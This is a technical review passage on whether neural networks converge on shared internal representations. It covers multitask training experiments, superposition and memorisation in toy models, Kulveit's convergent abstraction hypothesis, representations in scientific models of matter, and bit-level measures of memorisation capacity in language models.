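The multitask scaling hypothesis is the easiest of the three to test in a controlled experiment. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to answer geometrical questions about 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether one city lies inside a shape formed by others. Each city had a random number as its name, so a network could learn a city's location only from the answers.

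Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Those trained on distances formed thread-like structures, those trained on angles formed a two-dimensional sheet, and those trained on compass directions formed separate clusters. Even networks trained on the same task varied considerably depending on their random starting points.

Park then compared pairs of networks that were each trained on two or three tasks but had no task in common. Their average CKA was substantially higher than that of single-task networks and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. For example, a network trained on distances and areas could closely resemble one trained on angles and compass directions. Training on the same task therefore cannot explain the similarity.

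However, the single-task networks already had much of the same content. Using a linear readout, Park could recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from every kind of single-task network except the one trained on a task that networks couldn't learn alone. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a conference abstract describing the same design, reports that training on several tasks enlarged the map of the world in the activations until it dominated them. The rise in CKA is therefore mainly evidence that the arrangement and prominence of features converged. It doesn't show that the networks had lacked a shared feature before.

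The experiment also illustrates how limited capacity can favour a shared representation. Storing the coordinates of all the cities takes at most about 115,000 bits, while storing a million separate ten-bit answers would take ten million. Yet the networks still had to memorise a table of locations to make this saving, since the cities' random names don't indicate where they are. They could then use each location to answer many questions.

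Park attributes the convergence to the diversity of tasks rather than just the quantity of data, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Every network processed 42 million training examples, but each task had its own set of one million. A network with one task therefore trained on each example 42 times, while a network with two tasks trained on twice as many different examples 21 times each. Some of the difference between networks might come from repeating each example fewer times, which gives the network less opportunity to memorise it.

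Another experiment shows that a network with a shared map can still store new facts separately. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After further training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in other tasks, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. When the training combined distances with another task, a readout that worked for real cities put the new ones in the wrong places, with errors nearly ten times as large as when distances were left out. Park suggests that the network had encoded the new cities in directions outside the shared map, but describes the findings as correlational.

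Park calls the result partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, since it comes from small networks with one architecture, trained on one kind of data. The tasks were also unusually favourable to convergence, because every answer depends on the same two coordinates per city.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that have less in common. Some were operations on whole numbers, such as addition and reversing digits, and others involved permutations, or orderings of a list. The paper measured how well a linear readout could predict properties that a network had never been trained on. For transformers trained on whole numbers, the readout explained 20% of the variance with one task and 37% with sixteen. A simpler type of network showed no such trend.

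For permutations the share rose from 21% to 30%, but an untrained network already reached about 21%. Similarity between networks was much lower than in Park's experiment. When each network was trained on one property, the average CKA was 0.14 between networks whose properties were mathematically related and 0.09 between the others. When each was trained on four properties, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, which fits Park's finding that more tasks increase alignment. But within that experiment, CKA didn't rise consistently as Meng and colleagues increased the number of related properties. They also kept the total amount of training fixed, so networks with more tasks were trained less on each one.

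### When tasks force a shared representation

A theorem in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) helps explain why the choice of tasks matters. It concerns a learner that receives noisy observations of a point with D hidden coordinates. Each task is to decide which side of a boundary the point lies on. The boundary is a line if D is 2 and a plane if D is 3. The learner is optimal if it always reports the correct probability that the point lies on a given side, given its observations.

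These probabilities reveal distances. For observations with noise σ, the distance d from the estimated point to a boundary is

d = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p)

where t is the number of observations, p is the reported probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.2 and four observations, a probability of 84% means that the point is about 0.1 from the boundary, while 98% means about 0.2. In two dimensions, the distances from two lines that aren't parallel are enough to locate the point. In general, the learner must encode an estimate of all D coordinates if there are at least D tasks and their boundaries cover every direction. Noise is essential, because without it the learner could answer 0 or 1 each time and reveal nothing about distance.

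Under these conditions, two optimal learners with different tasks must both encode the hidden coordinates. The theorem's assumptions exclude a pure memoriser, since a table of training answers wouldn't give correct probabilities for new observations. They still allow a learner that encodes the coordinates and also memorises particular cases.

Vafidis and colleagues tested the prediction on several kinds of network. With two hidden coordinates and enough tasks, a linear readout fitted on three quarters of the space explained about 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates.

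Networks trained to perform one task at a time, with a signal indicating which one, instead formed a separate solution for each of two tasks, and the hidden coordinates could no longer be recovered. This is a small example of a network meeting its constraints one by one. Park's networks also answered one named task at a time but still formed a common map, so this doesn't always happen.

### Whether limited resources help or hurt

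Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks. A system with one purpose, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, might do better with a shortcut that has little connection to a general model of reality. They add that such shortcuts will matter more if energy and computing power start to limit scaling.

Vafidis and colleagues argue that energy limits could have the opposite effect. If a network's tasks cover the hidden coordinates, it can't drop those coordinates without losing accuracy, but it can save energy by dropping activity that its tasks don't need. The remaining activity should be more alike across networks. They leave experiments on this to future work.

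The two positions are compatible if they apply to different systems. Limited resources would push a network with one narrow task towards a shortcut, and a network with many varied tasks towards what those tasks have in common.

Superposition complicates the second case, because how much a constraint discourages memorisation depends on which resource it limits. A memorised feature is inactive almost all the time, so a penalty on activity barely discourages it. A limit on width encourages more overlap between features. Only a limit on how many bits the parameters can store restricts memorisation directly.

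## The objection that networks make room by packing in memorised examples

The argument from scarcity predicts that a network without room for every particular case will learn general concepts instead. The objection is that superposition makes room for the cases. No published paper seems to set out this objection in full, but it follows from findings in several papers, together with a few inferences:

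1. A network's capacity is limited, so it cannot store everything that would lower its training loss.
2. Superposition lets a layer represent many more sparse features than it has dimensions, with little interference.
3. Memorised features are ideal for superposition, because two of them are rarely present at once.
4. A network under capacity pressure can therefore lower its loss by packing in more memorised features, and need not replace them with general ones.
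5. Memorised features come from the accidents of one training set, so they are idiosyncratic in content.
6. Capacity pressure is therefore no reason to expect different networks to share features.

The first three steps have support in the literature. Shi and colleagues explain why a layer can't carry unlimited information. If its m activations all lie between −R and R, and values less than δ apart are indistinguishable, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. Elhage and colleagues found the saving from superposition in toy networks. Henighan and colleagues called memorised text "a perfect candidate for superposition", but they were trying to explain overfitting and drew no conclusion about whether networks share concepts. The last three steps are inferences from this work.

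The objection doesn't require that networks learn no general features. It only requires that a shortage of capacity doesn't favour them.

### Five examples in two dimensions

Henighan and colleagues generated artificial examples with 10,000 features, each present with probability 0.001, so an example contained ten features on average. They gave each present feature a random value between 0 and 1, then scaled every example to length one. The network had to compress an example into two numbers and reconstruct all 10,000 values from them. It used the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, then added a bias for each feature and applied a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues had trained the earlier toy models on an endless supply of new examples, but these networks trained on a fixed set of T examples for 50,000 updates.

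When T was small, Henighan and colleagues found no clear shape in a plot of the feature directions. But when they plotted the two numbers the network computed for each training example, the points formed a regular polygon with T corners.

The case T = 5 can be worked out by hand. The five examples contain about 50 features in total, and there is roughly a 90% chance that no feature appears in more than one of them. Suppose the network maps the examples to the corners of a regular pentagon, at distance r from the centre, and a feature has value v in the one example that contains it. When the network receives any of the five examples, its raw reading for that feature is v times the overlap between the received example's corner and the corner of the example that contains the feature. This overlap is r² if the two corners are the same, 0.309r² if they are neighbours and −0.809r² otherwise.

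For a perfect reconstruction, the feature's bias b must satisfy

r²v + b = v and 0.309r²v + b ≤ 0

The smallest pentagon that meets both conditions has r² = 1/(1 − 0.309), or about 1.447, and b = −0.447v. The readings are then:

| Where the feature occurs | Raw reading | With the bias | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the example received | 1.447v | v | v |
| In a neighbouring example | 0.447v | 0 | 0 |
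| In one of the other two | −1.171v | −1.618v | 0 |

The network can therefore recover about 50 feature values without error from two numbers, as long as the input is one of its five training examples.

To measure how much of the layer each example occupies, Henighan and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the pair of numbers for example i and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. An example with a dimension to itself has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon, the sum of squares is 2.5r², so each example has a dimensionality of r²/2.5r², or 2/5. The small training sets in the experiment followed the same rule, with a dimensionality of 2/T per example.

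Memorising the five examples barely helps the network with new ones. About 95% of new examples contain none of the 50 features that appear in the memorised five. If the weights for all other features are zero, the network maps these new examples to the centre of the pentagon and outputs zeros. The squared error is then 1, because every example has length one.

With thousands of training examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon instead, and the network barely represented the rest. These five are general features, because they help with any new example that contains them. Their dimensionality was below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to many small overlaps with the other 9,995 features.

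At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the error on new examples peaked. More data made the network worse before making it better, a pattern called double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged the error over four networks trained on different random examples at each size, and the peak remained. They also found double descent in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

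However, the changes in error were small. A network that always outputs zeros has an error of 1, and the peak was about 1.01. Recovering five of the 10,000 features perfectly would lower the error by only about 0.0005. The evidence that these networks changed from memorised to general features therefore comes mainly from the geometry.

### Two replications

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment with two hidden dimensions and found the same three ranges, but at different training-set sizes:

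| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean memorisation ends | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| General features appear | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest error on new examples | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Jermyn got the same results when he repeated his runs, and neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. An error of 5,000 means his networks' outputs were typically about 70 times as long as their inputs. This may be because a polygon with more corners has to be larger, which can greatly amplify an unfamiliar input. Jermyn's weights did keep growing between 100 and 1,000 examples, while those of Henighan and colleagues levelled off.

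Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made each ten times as common, and found double descent and very similar shapes. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers, and concluded that it should be fairly common. The two replications are evidence that a memorising range exists, but the sizes at which it ends depend on details of the setup.

Jermyn also repeated one example in a large training set. Two or three copies made no qualitative difference. With five copies in a set of 30,000, the network represented the repeated example alongside four general features and lost the fifth. This is the most direct support for the objection, because a memorised feature displaced a general one. However, the example had to be repeated, and most of the network's features remained general.

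### What the toy experiment leaves out

Henighan and colleagues chose a task that would make the effect as extreme as possible. Networks treat examples as features most clearly when the examples have nothing in common and are about the same length. In this task, two examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing a feature. Real texts share words, grammar and subjects, so even a small collection contains something general to learn. Scaling every example to length one also made memorisation easier, although a network with separate weights for compression and reconstruction can memorise without this scaling.

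The experiment also limited the network's width much more than its capacity. With two hidden dimensions, the network still has 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases. Specifying which ten of 10,000 features an example contains takes about 111 bits, so five examples need about 555 bits, plus the bits for the features' values. A network with 30,000 parameters has enough space for this.

In principle, a polygon can hold any number of examples that share no features. But adding examples brings its corners closer together, so its radius has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. By the calculation used for the pentagon, the radius is about 22 for 100 examples and 225 for 1,000. Henighan and colleagues note that memorising any number of examples this way requires unlimited numerical precision, which no real network has.

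The change to general features is also what we would expect if the argument from scarcity were right, so the experiment as a whole supports the objection less than its small-data results suggest. This doesn't show that a shortage of capacity caused the change, since larger training sets also repeat each feature more often.

### Superposition in language models

Evidence that large language models use superposition is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting networks, calls it a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but so could other causes. Sparse autoencoders can recover interpretable features even from networks that don't use superposition.

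Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would become more or less common as models grew. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the way larger models improve as evidence that these models rely heavily on superposition. A language model's loss tends to fall as a power of its size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. To explain this pattern, Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on features that occurred at different frequencies and varied how many of them the networks represented.

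When a network represented only the most common features, its loss came from the features it left out, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how steeply feature frequency dropped from the most common to the rarest. When a network represented all the features in overlapping directions, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for width m, across a wide range of frequency distributions.

The explanation is geometrical. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves the squared error. The toy networks' most common features overlapped about as little as the geometry allows, which also gives a squared overlap of about 1/m. If feature frequencies fall steeply enough, less common features with larger overlaps dominate the loss, and the loss follows a different power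 of the width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has since generalised this theory.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width would therefore reduce that part by about 47%.

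This is good evidence that output heads use overlapping directions, since they represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The evidence that interference causes the loss to fall this way is weaker, because the layers before the output head also contribute to the loss, and Liu, Liu and Gore did not measure superposition there. Shi and colleagues accept that the match supports an interpretation of the output head, but say it doesn't identify the mechanism throughout the network.

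The result supports the objection only to a limited extent. Tokens are general features, because a word such as "river" recurs in many documents. The toy networks received new examples at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorise. Both parts of the study therefore concern how networks use superposition to fit in general features.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) bears more directly on how networks respond to limited capacity. It used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively has and how that number changes under adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to fool the network. The number could rise when the task was simple and capacity was ample, but it fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited. The objection suggests instead that networks under such pressure could pack in more features.

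Adversarial training is an unusual kind of pressure, though. The estimate also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, and it doesn't separate memorised features from general ones. On simple algorithmic tasks, networks had about as many features as neurons by the same measure, so networks don't always use much superposition.

### Storing features and computing with them

Henighan and colleagues' toy network only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model that recites a passage has to recognise the opening and then produce words that aren't in its input.

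With superposition, the first of these needs little width. As with other sparse features, the width needed grows only logarithmically with the number of passages, provided that few are present at once.

Connecting each passage with its continuation costs much more. Suppose there are a million passages and a million continuations, and no rule determines which continuation belongs to which passage. There are 1,000,000! ways to pair them. A network that has learned one pairing must have different parameters from a network of the same design that has learned another, so the parameters need at least

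log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.5 million bits

This is about 18.5 bits per passage. A network with a single square weight matrix and one bit per weight would need to be about 4,300 neurons wide.

Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit that sets a limit of this kind. It covers networks that must be able to learn any reordering of their inputs, or any ordered list of N logical ANDs, each true when two particular features are both present. The number of bits in the parameters must grow at least in proportion to N log N, even if the network may err on a fixed share of the relevant inputs. Superposition can't avoid this limit, because the proof counts the different behaviours the parameters must distinguish, however the network arranges its features. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes in superposition with a width of order √N log N, close to the minimum.

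The limit applies to being able to learn any task in a family. A particular task may require far fewer resources if it follows a rule. Shi and colleagues give an example from Hänni and colleagues, who designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. Each neuron receives a random selection of inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, a later layer averages the neurons that receive both members.

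If the number of inputs present at once is fixed, the width this design needs grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. That is still about 25 billion for a million inputs, before constant factors, so the design isn't practical. But it illustrates why regular tasks take less room. The network doesn't have to store an arbitrary list of pairs, so its connections can be random.

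Training may not find an efficient design even when one exists. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. However, Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's training target also included a linear mixture of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed that mixture.

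Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the task without the mixture. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons, which it shared with other features. Squared error was enough to make the toy models of Elhage and colleagues store features in superposition, but it wasn't enough to make networks compute in superposition on this task. Shi and colleagues caution against treating this as a general rule, since the result comes from one task and design.

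All this weakens the inference that if storage takes little capacity, memorisation does too. Once a network's parameters are full, it can memorise another arbitrary association only by losing something else. Replacing many memorised cases with a rule would then free space. The objection is strongest for narrow networks whose parameters still have room, and weakest for networks whose parameters can store few more bits.

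### From memorised to idiosyncratic

The weakest step in the objection is the claim that memorised features are idiosyncratic in content, which already fails for the Gettysburg Address.

Henighan and colleagues' task provides another counterexample. Suppose two networks train on the same five examples and each arranges them in a pentagon. Both networks then have the same five features, all of them memorised. They may still arrange them differently, because there are 12 ways to order five examples around a pentagon, not counting rotations and reflections.

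Now suppose two networks train on separate large samples, and each learns five general features. All 10,000 features are equally common and equally important, so the task gives the networks no reason to learn the same five. If each network's five are effectively random, the chance that they share any is about 1 in 400. The networks that generalise would therefore usually share no features, even though the networks that memorise have identical feature content.

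Real features differ in frequency and usefulness, so separate networks are more likely to learn the same general features than they are in this task. But the objection relies on inferring whether features are shared from whether they are memorised, and the example shows that this inference is unreliable.

The inference is much better when the networks' training sets don't overlap. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Models with too few parameters for their data learned the same function from training sets with no examples in common, while models with more than enough parameters memorised their own training sets. This supports the claim that memorisation can make networks differ, but it also suggests that limited capacity can make them agree, as the argument from scarcity predicts. However,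 the models agreed in the functions they computed, which doesn't establish that they had the same internal features.

Large language models fall between these cases because their training sets partly overlap. Whether what one model memorises is idiosyncratic to it therefore depends on how much training data it shares with other models, and the objection includes no assumption about that.

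## The view that convergence depends on shared data and design

Two language models are more likely to memorise the same things if their training data overlap. Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, made a similar claim about concepts in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which he posted in May 2026. He proposed that learners arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. He thinks this agreement can be real and useful but still break down when the learners' architecture or training changes.

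He adds that sharks and dolphins both have a spine, which evolved only once, and that their shared shape depends on it. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but have completely different bodies. The physics of water therefore explains the resemblance only among animals that already had much in common.

Kulveit expects learners to converge when their data, pressures and aims are similar and few solutions work. The more of their environment they share, the more concepts they should share, which he illustrates with aliens who land on Earth:

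| What the aliens share with us | Concepts they should share with us |
| --- | --- |
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure |
| Also a similar size and surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, tools, obstacles, markets |
| Also the study of Earth, or human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

On this view, convergence also depends on the learner's design. Kulveit's main example is image classifiers, whose labels match people's for ordinary photographs but not for slightly altered ones. He also thinks higher-level concepts probably depend on the lower-level ones a learner already has, though he doesn't develop the idea.

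### What agreement between learners can show

Kulveit accepts that learners converge, but denies that this alone is evidence about the world.

Suppose two language models both have a feature for sarcasm. Any learner that predicts human conversation well may need such a feature, or it may form only in learners like these two, which are both transformers trained to predict the next word of similar web text. Agreement is likely under either explanation. If its probability is 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second, someone who began with even odds should end up only 53% confident in the first. If the two learners had different senses, designs and data, the probability of agreement under the second explanation might be only 0.1, and the same finding would raise confidence in the first to 90%.

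*The Plan*, an update on the natural abstractions research programme, describes the hope of looking inside trained networks to learn about abstractions "out in the territory", meaning in the world. If Kulveit is right, researchers will need to compare very different networks to do this.

He accepts that the natural latent theorems identify one important source of convergence, but thinks they don't determine which abstractions a particular learner will use. His practical concern is concepts such as goodness. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If only a narrow range of learners would form that concept, the model's version might match ours in most cases but differ under strong optimisation.

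### Whether the distinction survives

One commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. The commenter wrote that if convergence required more shared pressures than these, the natural abstraction hypothesis would no longer be strong enough to be interesting. The commenter granted that agents with different senses might have some idiosyncratic concepts, and guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction.

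Others found the distinction unclear. A reply under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected, using Kulveit's own analogy, that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are aspects of one phenomenon, and that wings couldn't have evolved without those laws.

That is correct, but the laws of flight favour wings only in animals that would gain from flying and whose bodies can be modified for it. Convergence always depends on both the world and the learner, so the useful question is how far the learner can change before the concept disappears. A natural abstraction would recur in nearly any learner that predicts well with limited resources, while a merely convergent one would require the learners to be similar in other ways too. The distinction still holds, but as a matter of degree, and experiments can investigate it by changing the learner while keeping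 the world the same.

The appeal to universal pressures also leaves open what a system must predict and which resources it must economise on. A bat and a hawk both benefit from good predictions, but they predict different observations. Similarly, a network that is short of neurons and one that is short of parameter bits economise in different ways and may end up with different feature content.

Another commenter objected that clusters exist only relative to a way of measuring similarity. For example, the greys (128, 126, 126) and (126, 128, 128) are almost identical when described by their amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. When they are described by hue, saturation and lightness, their hues are on opposite sides of the colour wheel. The commenter argued that natural abstractions require one privileged space for finding clusters. Kulveit's hypothesis requires only that different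 learners use similar spaces, perhaps for contingent reasons.

A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory doesn't require choosing a space. They sampled points from two bell-shaped distributions, then warped the picture with a smooth, reversible transformation until no clusters were visible. In the shortest description of the points, each still comes from one of two sources.

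A reversible transformation preserves all the information about which source a dot came from. But someone who sees only the dots can divide them into two sources in many ways that predict the dots equally well. If four outcomes are equally likely, for example, we can pair the first with either the second or the third, and both pairings fit equally well. To favour the bell-shaped groups, a learner must prefer short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on the learner's language. Natural latents partly avoid this problem because they rely on what two observations share, however we describe each one.

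A further reply proposed comparing learners directly by training one on labels that another produced and checking whether both label new cases the same way. Many functions fit the training labels, and each new yes-or-no case rules out about half of those that remain. The two learners would therefore agree on 20 new cases by chance about once in a million trials. The test could show that two designs generalise alike, but learners can behave alike without having the same internal features.

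### Where packed memorisation fits

Kulveit's view can easily accommodate superposition, though he doesn't discuss it. Networks trained on similar data would share features for structure that appears frequently in that data. Each network would also have other features, packed into overlapping directions, that depend on its particular data and training run.

A simple calculation suggests where the core would end. Suppose two networks train on separate random samples of N documents, and a property occurs in a fraction p of all documents. The chance that a given sample contains it is

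1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With two samples of a million documents each, a property of one document in 100,000 is almost certain to appear in both. A property of one document in a million has a 63% chance of appearing in any given sample, and of the properties this rare that appear in at least one sample, 46% appear in both. For properties of one document in ten million, that share falls to 5%. Even when a property appears in both samples, the two networks may not both learn it, because that depends on their capacity and on how often they repeat each document.

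The core need not consist of natural abstractions. Requests to accept cookies are very common on web pages, so recognising them is useful for any network trained on unfiltered web text. A feature for them would be general and widely shared, but it would reflect a convention of the web. Agreement between networks on such a feature is stronger evidence about their common data than about the structure of the world.

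The objection from superposition still bears on Kulveit's view, because he treats compression, which saves bits by grouping similar things, as one of the strongest pressures towards shared concepts. If 1,000 dogs each need 100 bits to describe, and 80 of those bits are common to all, grouping them reduces the total from 100,000 bits to 20,080. Of those, 20,000 still describe individual dogs. Grouping therefore makes the general concept worth having, but whether the learner also keeps the details of individual dogs depends on how much capacity it has left.

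Kulveit's list of compression methods includes random projection, which shortens a list of numbers by mixing them at random. Superposition with random directions does the same. This kind of compression reduces the number of dimensions without grouping anything, so it gives no reason to expect shared concepts.

Shared environments are a separate reason for convergence in his account, and superposition doesn't weaken it, so his view depends less on scarcity than the original argument did. But his view can explain agreement and disagreement equally well unless someone specifies in advance which changes to the data or design should matter.

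### Evidence from models of matter

Scientific models let researchers compare the influence of data and design. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of these models take chemical formulas written as text, and others take the positions of atoms in three dimensions. They gave the models 50,000 structures from each of four datasets, along with proteins from a fifth, and recorded the activations in the last hidden layer. Their main score was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are near neighbours in both models.

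The reported total of 59 models includes a random baseline and three language models that are each counted three times, once for each style of prompt. Nineteen more entries are variants of two architectures. The sample is therefore less diverse than its size suggests.

Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions agreed somewhat about small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the molecules all being close to their lowest-energy shapes, so that a string left out little of the information in the positions. Models of protein sequences and protein structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best such pairs for small molecules. A workshop version with 49 models, also titled *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, called the agreement between input types for molecules and materials "modest".

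The test of familiar inputs used OMat24, a dataset of inorganic materials that many of the models had trained on. The more accurately a model predicted the energies of 1,000 of these materials, the more it resembled the best performer, UMA Medium. Shared data may explain some of this trend, because UMA Medium and several of its competitors had trained on OMat24. However, Edamadaka and colleagues also saw the trend within families of models, including one whose members had all trained on OMat24.

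Weaker models differed from one another on these materials, and training data influenced similarity more than architecture did. For example, models with the eSEN architecture trained on OMat24 were more like models with a different architecture trained on the same dataset than like eSEN models trained on an older one. This is what we would expect on Kulveit's view.

Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar inputs from OMol25, a dataset that includes large molecules unlike the inorganic materials most of the atomic models had trained on. The UMA models were an exception, since they had trained on OMol25. Almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained very similar information, and the similarities between models now followed architecture rather than training data. This is the clearest evidence here that agreement can come from the models' design,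 because that is why these models agreed even though they represented the molecules badly.

Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models collapse onto a "low-information representation". Part of their evidence is a measure called information imbalance,

Δ(f → g) = 2r/N

where N is the number of structures and r is the average rank, in model g, of each structure's nearest neighbour in model f. If there are 1,000 structures and r is 10, the imbalance is 0.02, so f's neighbours predict g's well. If r is 500, the imbalance is 1 and they predict nothing. Most pairs of models had low values in both directions on OMol25.

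Low values show that two models contain the same information, but not how much. Two models that represented only the size of a molecule would have low values, as would two excellent models. The claim that information is missing therefore rests mainly on the models' large errors in predicting energy. Some of that error may arise because the energies in OMol25 come from a different approximation to quantum mechanics than the one most of the materials models learned. Describing the representations also took about ten variables on both OMat24 and OMol25, so the models hadn't reduced the unfamiliar molecules to a handful of properties.

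The measures also differ on where the models are most alike. Near neighbours matched better on the familiar materials, while measures of the whole space showed more agreement on the unfamiliar molecules. None of the measures distinguishes differences in which features the models represent from differences in how those features are arranged.

Other results suggest that the training method also matters. Some of the models of matter are built so that rotating a structure always rotates the predicted forces with it. One version of Orb V3 lacks this guarantee, but its training penalises violations, and its representations closely resembled those of models that have the guarantee. A version without the penalty resembled them only weakly, although it also calculates forces differently. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, a separate study of networks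 that predict atomic forces and energies, found that models keep a strong bias from their original training after further training on new data.

*Self-supervision drives representational convergence in medical foundation models more than clinical supervision* (2026) compared 18 image models and 7 text models. It reports that self-supervision, in which a network learns from data without human labels, contributed more to convergence than training on clinical labels.

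## When networks memorise and when they generalise

The models of matter show that shared training data can make networks alike, but they don't show what a network does when its training data exceed its capacity. It should replace memorised cases with general features if the argument from scarcity is right, or keep storing individual cases in superposition if the objection from superposition is right. To test which is right, researchers need to measure how much a network has memorised separately from how much it has learned about the data in general.

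### Measuring memorisation in bits

A model that completes a training text correctly hasn't necessarily memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and then states the answer. A model that produces the right number may have stored the text or learned to do arithmetic.

Their solution is to compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the same kind of data. A model that assigns probability p to a text can compress it to about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. The unintended memorisation of a text x is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the reference model's code:

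log₂ [p(x) / p_ref(x)], or zero if this is negative

If encoding a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about the text. Any other information the trained model contains about the text counts as generalisation.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity using data that allow no generalisation. They generated strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. One string gives no information about another, so a network can lower its training loss only by memorising. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes. The networks memorised small sets completely, but on larger sets the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters stored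 about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

Once the network was full, extra strings didn't increase the total amount it memorised, so it memorised less of each one. A shortage of capacity therefore doesn't produce general features by itself, because these strings had nothing in common for a general feature to represent.

The figure of 3.6 bits is a lower bound, because training may not find the parameters that store the most. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

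### Text that exceeds a network's capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated passages of web text. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set until the networks were nearly full, then fell. The loss on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the networks' capacity. In almost the same words as the argument from scarcity, Morris and colleagues suggest as "one theory" that a network that can no longer memorise examples individually has to share information between them to save space, and that this leads to generalisation.

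Part of the fall may come from how memorisation was measured. The reference in this comparison was the model that compressed the test data best, which could be much larger than the trained network. As the training set grows, the smaller network predicts more and more passages worse than the reference does, and each of those passages counts as zero memorisation. Suppose a network has stored details of a passage that shorten its code from 300 bits to 220. If the reference model needs only 200 bits, the passage still counts as zero.

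Another of their tests avoids this problem. They gave each network the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it reproduced the rest exactly. Networks trained on very small sets always did. As the sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages outside the training set. At that point, the successful completions came from generalisation. This is good evidence that networks trained on large sets don't memorise most passages word for word, although they could still store fragments.

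Even a network trained on more data than it could memorise still memorised some passages. In a network with 20 million parameters, the most memorised passages tended to be those with the rarest words. Of the top twenty, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew, though the training set was mostly English. The network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. This makes sense if networks need recurring material to learn general features, since a few Japanese sentences are not enough to learn Japanese.

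### How much a large language model could memorise

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store at most 28.8 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits per training token, so the model can't have memorised most of its training data, even if it stored nothing else.

The model could still have memorised millions of rare items. Suppose memorising a 50-token passage takes 150 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. One per cent of the model's capacity would then hold about 1.9 million passages, which together make up less than a thousandth of one per cent of the training set. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* notes that researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, so two million memorised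 features would be a substantial number, even though the passages are a negligible share of the data.

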